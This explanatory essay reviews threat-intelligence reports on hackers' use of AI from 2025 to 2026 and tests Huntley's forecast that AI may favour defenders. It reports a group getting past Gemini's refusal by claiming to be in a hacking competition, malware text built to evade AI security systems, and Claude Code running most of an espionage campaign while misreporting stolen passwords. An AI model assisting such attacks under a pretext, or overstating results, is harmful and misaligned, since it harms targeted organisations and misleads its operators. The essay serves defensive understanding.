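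The clearest example is PROMPTSTEAL, which GTIG found the Russian group APT28 using against Ukraine in June 2025. The program was disguised as an image generator, but in the background it queried Qwen, a freely available Chinese model, for commands to collect information about the computer and copy the user's documents. It then ran the commands and sent the results to the hackers. This was the first time GTIG had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

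The technique was new, but it probably did not let APT28 do much that it couldn't do already. Hackers have long used malware to steal documents, and a competent programmer could have written the commands in advance. Keeping the commands out of the file probably makes the malware harder for security software to recognise, but the malware stops working if the company hosting the model cuts off its access.

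QUIETVAULT, one of the other two families in real use, stole developers' access tokens and then used AI tools already on the victim's computer to look for more secrets. The other, FRUITSHELL, contained text meant to get past AI security systems, so it is better evidence of defenders' use of AI than of attackers'.

PROMPTFLUX, a more ambitious experimental program, prompted Gemini to rewrite the malware's code to avoid antivirus software, and one version was meant to do this every hour. But some of its features were unfinished, and Google found that it could not yet compromise a device or network. On the day of the report, Sandra Joyce wrote that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" AI-enabled malware, which better describes the five families as a whole.

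A less dramatic case in the same report may be more important. The Iranian group Temp.Zagros had relied on publicly available tools, but was now using Gemini for research to help it develop its own malware. Google called this "an evolution in the group's capability". Developing malware was probably a new skill for the group, although Google did not show that the group would have failed without AI. The group also made the mistake of giving Gemini a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

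Gemini's safeguards were also less effective than in the January study, when all the jailbreaks failed. A Chinese group asked for help finding weaknesses in a system it had already compromised, and Gemini refused. When the group claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, Gemini gave it useful information. Google said it had since strengthened the model against such requests.

### A campaign run largely by Claude

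Later that month, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic had detected the campaign in September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

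Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code, collected passwords and sorted stolen data, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. In June, one of OpenAI's users was only researching this kind of automation, and a few months later a government-backed group was using it against real targets.

Despite the 80–90% figure, the operation still depended on people for decisions such as choosing a target or approving the use of a stolen password, though each may have taken only a few minutes. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have passwords that didn't work. The individual techniques were familiar, since the group mostly used standard security tools, but a few people could now supervise many attacks at once.

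### Google's February 2026 report and its critic

Google was more restrained in February 2026, when it said it had not seen government-backed groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". A capability must do much more than be new to meet that standard. PROMPTSTEAL, for example, was new but hardly altered the threat landscape.

Google also wrote that hackers were interested in agentic AI but that it had not yet seen evidence of these capabilities in real attacks. Anthropic had described such an attack three months earlier. Google was presumably reporting only what GTIG itself had observed.

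GTIG had better evidence than before that prompts led to attacks. A group it calls UNC6418 used Gemini to look for particular people's email addresses and login details. Shortly afterwards, the group targeted all those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector.

Ilia Kolochenko, chief executive of the security company ImmuniWeb, dismissed the February report as "poorly orchestrated PR" for Google's AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026). He argued that hackers' use of AI does not show that AI can write sophisticated malware or carry out a whole attack. That is true, but Google had not claimed otherwise. Kolochenko also thinks AI can speed up simple tasks even for APT groups, which is close to Google's view.

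He also argued that Google might be legally liable for attacks by hackers it knew were using Gemini, since better safeguards and customer checks would have been cheap. The February report gives a reason to doubt that safeguards are so easy. HONESTCUE, an experimental malware program, sent Gemini a prompt for code that would look harmless to anyone who did not know the prompt's source. Customer checks might do more, but by May GTIG was finding hackers who used intermediaries and automated sign-ups to get anonymous access to AI models.

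Kolochenko's suspicion about Google's motives is more reasonable, because Google sells protection against the attacks it describes. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* combined a warning about autonomous attacks with promotion of the product Google AI Threat Defense. That commercial interest is a good reason to look for confirmation from people who aren't selling anything, but it doesn't make the findings wrong, and Google was also admitting that its own chatbot had helped hackers.

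### The zero-day exploit of May 2026

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed a hacker had developed with AI. Criminal groups were planning to use it on a large scale against a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. The exploit got around two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, but the attackers still needed a valid username and password. GTIG worked with the tool's developer to disclose the flaw, and thought it might have prevented the attack.

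Google had "high confidence" that AI had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it did not think the model was Gemini. The code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, both typical of a language model. These features are strong evidence that AI wrote the code, but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a chatbot to write the exploit.

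The type of flaw gives some further support. The developer had written an exception into the code that contradicted the security check. Conventional scanning tools tend to miss such mistakes because they mainly look for crashes and mishandled data. Language models are better at detecting when code does not do what its author intended.

Google did not say whether the criminals could have found the flaw without AI, so it is unclear whether AI gave them a skill they had lacked. The flaw was previously unknown, as in any zero-day exploit, but people were finding errors of this kind long before AI.

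There was also no sign of a general surge by the end of 2025. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-day flaws that attackers exploited that year, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The counts include only flaws that GTIG knew about and end before the May case.

Government-backed groups also used AI to work on software flaws. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether attack code worked. Google judged that the resulting collection of exploits "would be impractical to manage without AI assistance". Each check was ordinary work, but the group probably could not have had the whole collection without AI. A large enough productivity gain can therefore give an attacker a new capability.

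Russian hackers, who had barely used Gemini in 2024, were now attacking Ukrainian organisations with malware that contained AI-written filler code. One program included 32 checks for daylight saving time, apparently to make it look harmless.

### Agentic attacks in late 2026

In the May report, GTIG also described a suspected Chinese group using AI agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents looked for weaknesses and chose which tool to use next, with little supervision.

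By September, GTIG had a clear case of a successful agentic attack. An attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used an AI coding chatbot and written instructions to build a system for stealing login credentials. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that the attacker planned and built the system and compromised thousands of credentials with it, all in under six hours. The system fixed its own technical problems and changed its internet addresses without an operator. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) attributes the attack to a criminal group called TeamPCP, while SiliconANGLE mentions only a suspected financially motivated attacker.

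Stealing credentials is not new, so this case mainly shows gains in speed and volume. Those gains can be important because, as SecurityWeek noted, AI let attackers work on a scale more often associated with governments. Government-backed groups were pursuing similar gains, and one Chinese group was trying to build a system that would both break into computers and continue the attack afterwards. By then, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* (Woollacott, 2026) quoted Google's researchers as assuming that every attacker used AI in some way.

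Google titled its 16 November report *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. According to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* (2026), attackers were linking several steps into automated workflows, so that a person no longer had to direct every action. They were also using AI to compare software before and after an update. The differences can reveal the flaw that the update fixes, and attackers can then exploit that flaw on computers that haven't installed the update. Experts already did this by hand, but AI makes it faster.

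Most of the attacks in these reports used familiar techniques, so Google's original judgement on this point still seems broadly right nearly two years later. This is consistent with Google's claim about a threshold, because a familiar attack can become much more dangerous when AI runs it. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts for Anthropic and similarly questioned whether an attacker's technical sophistication shows how much risk they pose.

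### Huntley's prediction

In his 2024 talk, Huntley said that attackers had always had an "overwhelming advantage", because defenders must protect everything while an attacker needs only one weakness. Nikkei Asia wrote in its headline that he predicted AI "will flip" this advantage, but in the longer quotation he said only that the balance of power "may change", and he warned that attackers were using AI too.

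He gave three reasons for his optimism:

- **Data:** Google and other technology companies have vast amounts of security data, which AI can help them use.
- **Help for weaker organisations:** AI can give many organisations defences that only the best-protected ones used to have.
- **Automation at scale:** AI can work around the clock on widely used platforms, and so protect even an organisation with no security staff.

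By May 2026 Huntley sounded less confident. In an interview in Fortune India's *"AI is industrialising cybercrime", says Google Threat Intelligence CTO* (Jain, 2026), he said that cybercrime had already become industrialised and that AI was "accelerating that trend". The Mainstream's *AI-driven cyberattacks are becoming faster and harder to detect* also quotes him as saying "we are in an arms race" and "we don't have days to patch anymore". He warned that defenders who work at human speed will lose to attackers who work at computer speed.

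According to The Mainstream, GTIG said that AI is not creating entirely new threats, so this should not count as Huntley's own view. It would be consistent with what he said about acceleration, but he could believe that AI is mainly speeding up attacks without ruling out new threats.

### The shrinking time to patch

Invented numbers can illustrate Huntley's warning about patching. If attackers take five days to exploit a newly announced flaw and a company takes seven days to install the fix, the company is exposed for two days. If AI makes both sides twice as fast, the exposure falls to one day. But if attackers cut their time to six hours and the company cuts its time to three days, the exposure rises to 2.75 days, even though the company patches more than twice as fast as before.

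Once attackers need only six hours, getting faster gains them little, because even an instant attack would add just six hours to the company's exposure. The result then depends mostly on how quickly the company can patch, which supports Huntley's emphasis on defenders' speed.

Attackers already seem close to this point, judging by the real figures. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reported in July that organisations might have only hours to install a fix. Microsoft had just released fixes for more than 600 flaws in a month, a record. AI is only one cause of the shorter time. Google also pointed to Chinese espionage groups that had become better at developing exploits quickly and sharing them with one another.

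Patching cannot stop attacks that begin before a fix exists. According to The Tribune's *Shadow AI bigger threat than hackers as cyberattacks accelerate in AI era*, Manish Gupta of Google DeepMind put the average time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days. This presumably means that, on average, attacks began a week before a fix existed. A few flaws that hackers exploited secretly for months could account for much of that average, but defenders still need ways to stop intruders who get in through a flaw that has no fix yet.

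### Testing Huntley's three reasons

Defenders' data has probably helped most against phishing. Google told Huntley's audience in 2024 that Gmail blocked 99.9% of phishing and spam. According to The Mainstream's account of the 2026 interview, phishing had fallen from nearly 22% of intrusions a few years earlier to about 6%, even though writing phishing messages was one of hackers' first uses of AI. The share could have fallen partly because other attacks increased, and 33% of incidents in the Asia-Pacific region involved exploits at the time of the interview.

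Data gives defenders less of an advantage when attackers are studying a software update, because anyone can obtain the update. Attackers can also collect security data. In May, GTIG found hackers experimenting with a collection of more than 85,000 past software flaws to help an AI model find new ones. But defenders know their own networks better than an intruder does, and this is probably the more durable part of Huntley's case. *How AI leverages deep context as the defender's advantage* (deSouza, 2026) makes a similar argument for Google Cloud.

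Helping weaker organisations could be very valuable, because security experts already know how to defend against many familiar attacks. But AI is also helping weaker attackers, as the September case suggests. A small hospital may get excellent advice from an AI tool about which flaws to fix, yet be unable to restart its equipment that afternoon to install the fixes. Having less time to patch is likely to hurt such organisations most, unless someone else can patch their systems for them.

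Automation is therefore the most important of Huntley's three reasons. Gupta said AI could cut a 30-minute security investigation to 60 seconds. Google also has AI agents that find software flaws and write fixes. But a fix does nothing until someone installs it, and organisations have good reasons to test updates before letting a machine change systems they depend on.

Defenders had not automated enough by November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Google, CrowdStrike and Kroll struggle to handle surge in AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) described attacks as overwhelming all three companies' security teams, including Google's Mandiant. These teams are among the best-equipped defenders in the world. Their difficulties show that attackers had increased their output faster than responders could. They don't show that automated defence fails, because companies call in Mandiant after their defences have already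 failed.

Security expert Bruce Schneier gave a less definite forecast than Huntley's. When Google's Anton Chuvakin asked him whether AI would favour attackers or defenders, he said he expected "an arms race for several years". Defenders could eventually win by using AI to find flaws before they release software, so that attackers never get a chance to exploit them. SecurityWeek was more pessimistic, arguing that new software will always bring new flaws. Even if developers get much better at finding flaws before release, people will keep using older software for years.

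Huntley's 2026 remarks are closer to Schneier's view than his 2024 talk was, but he does not seem to have reversed his position. Automation was already one of his reasons for optimism in 2024, and by 2026 he was saying that defenders would lose without it. In the published quotations he does not again predict that defenders will come out ahead, though he may have done so elsewhere in the interview. The simplest reading is that he still thinks AI can help defenders win if they let it act quickly enough.
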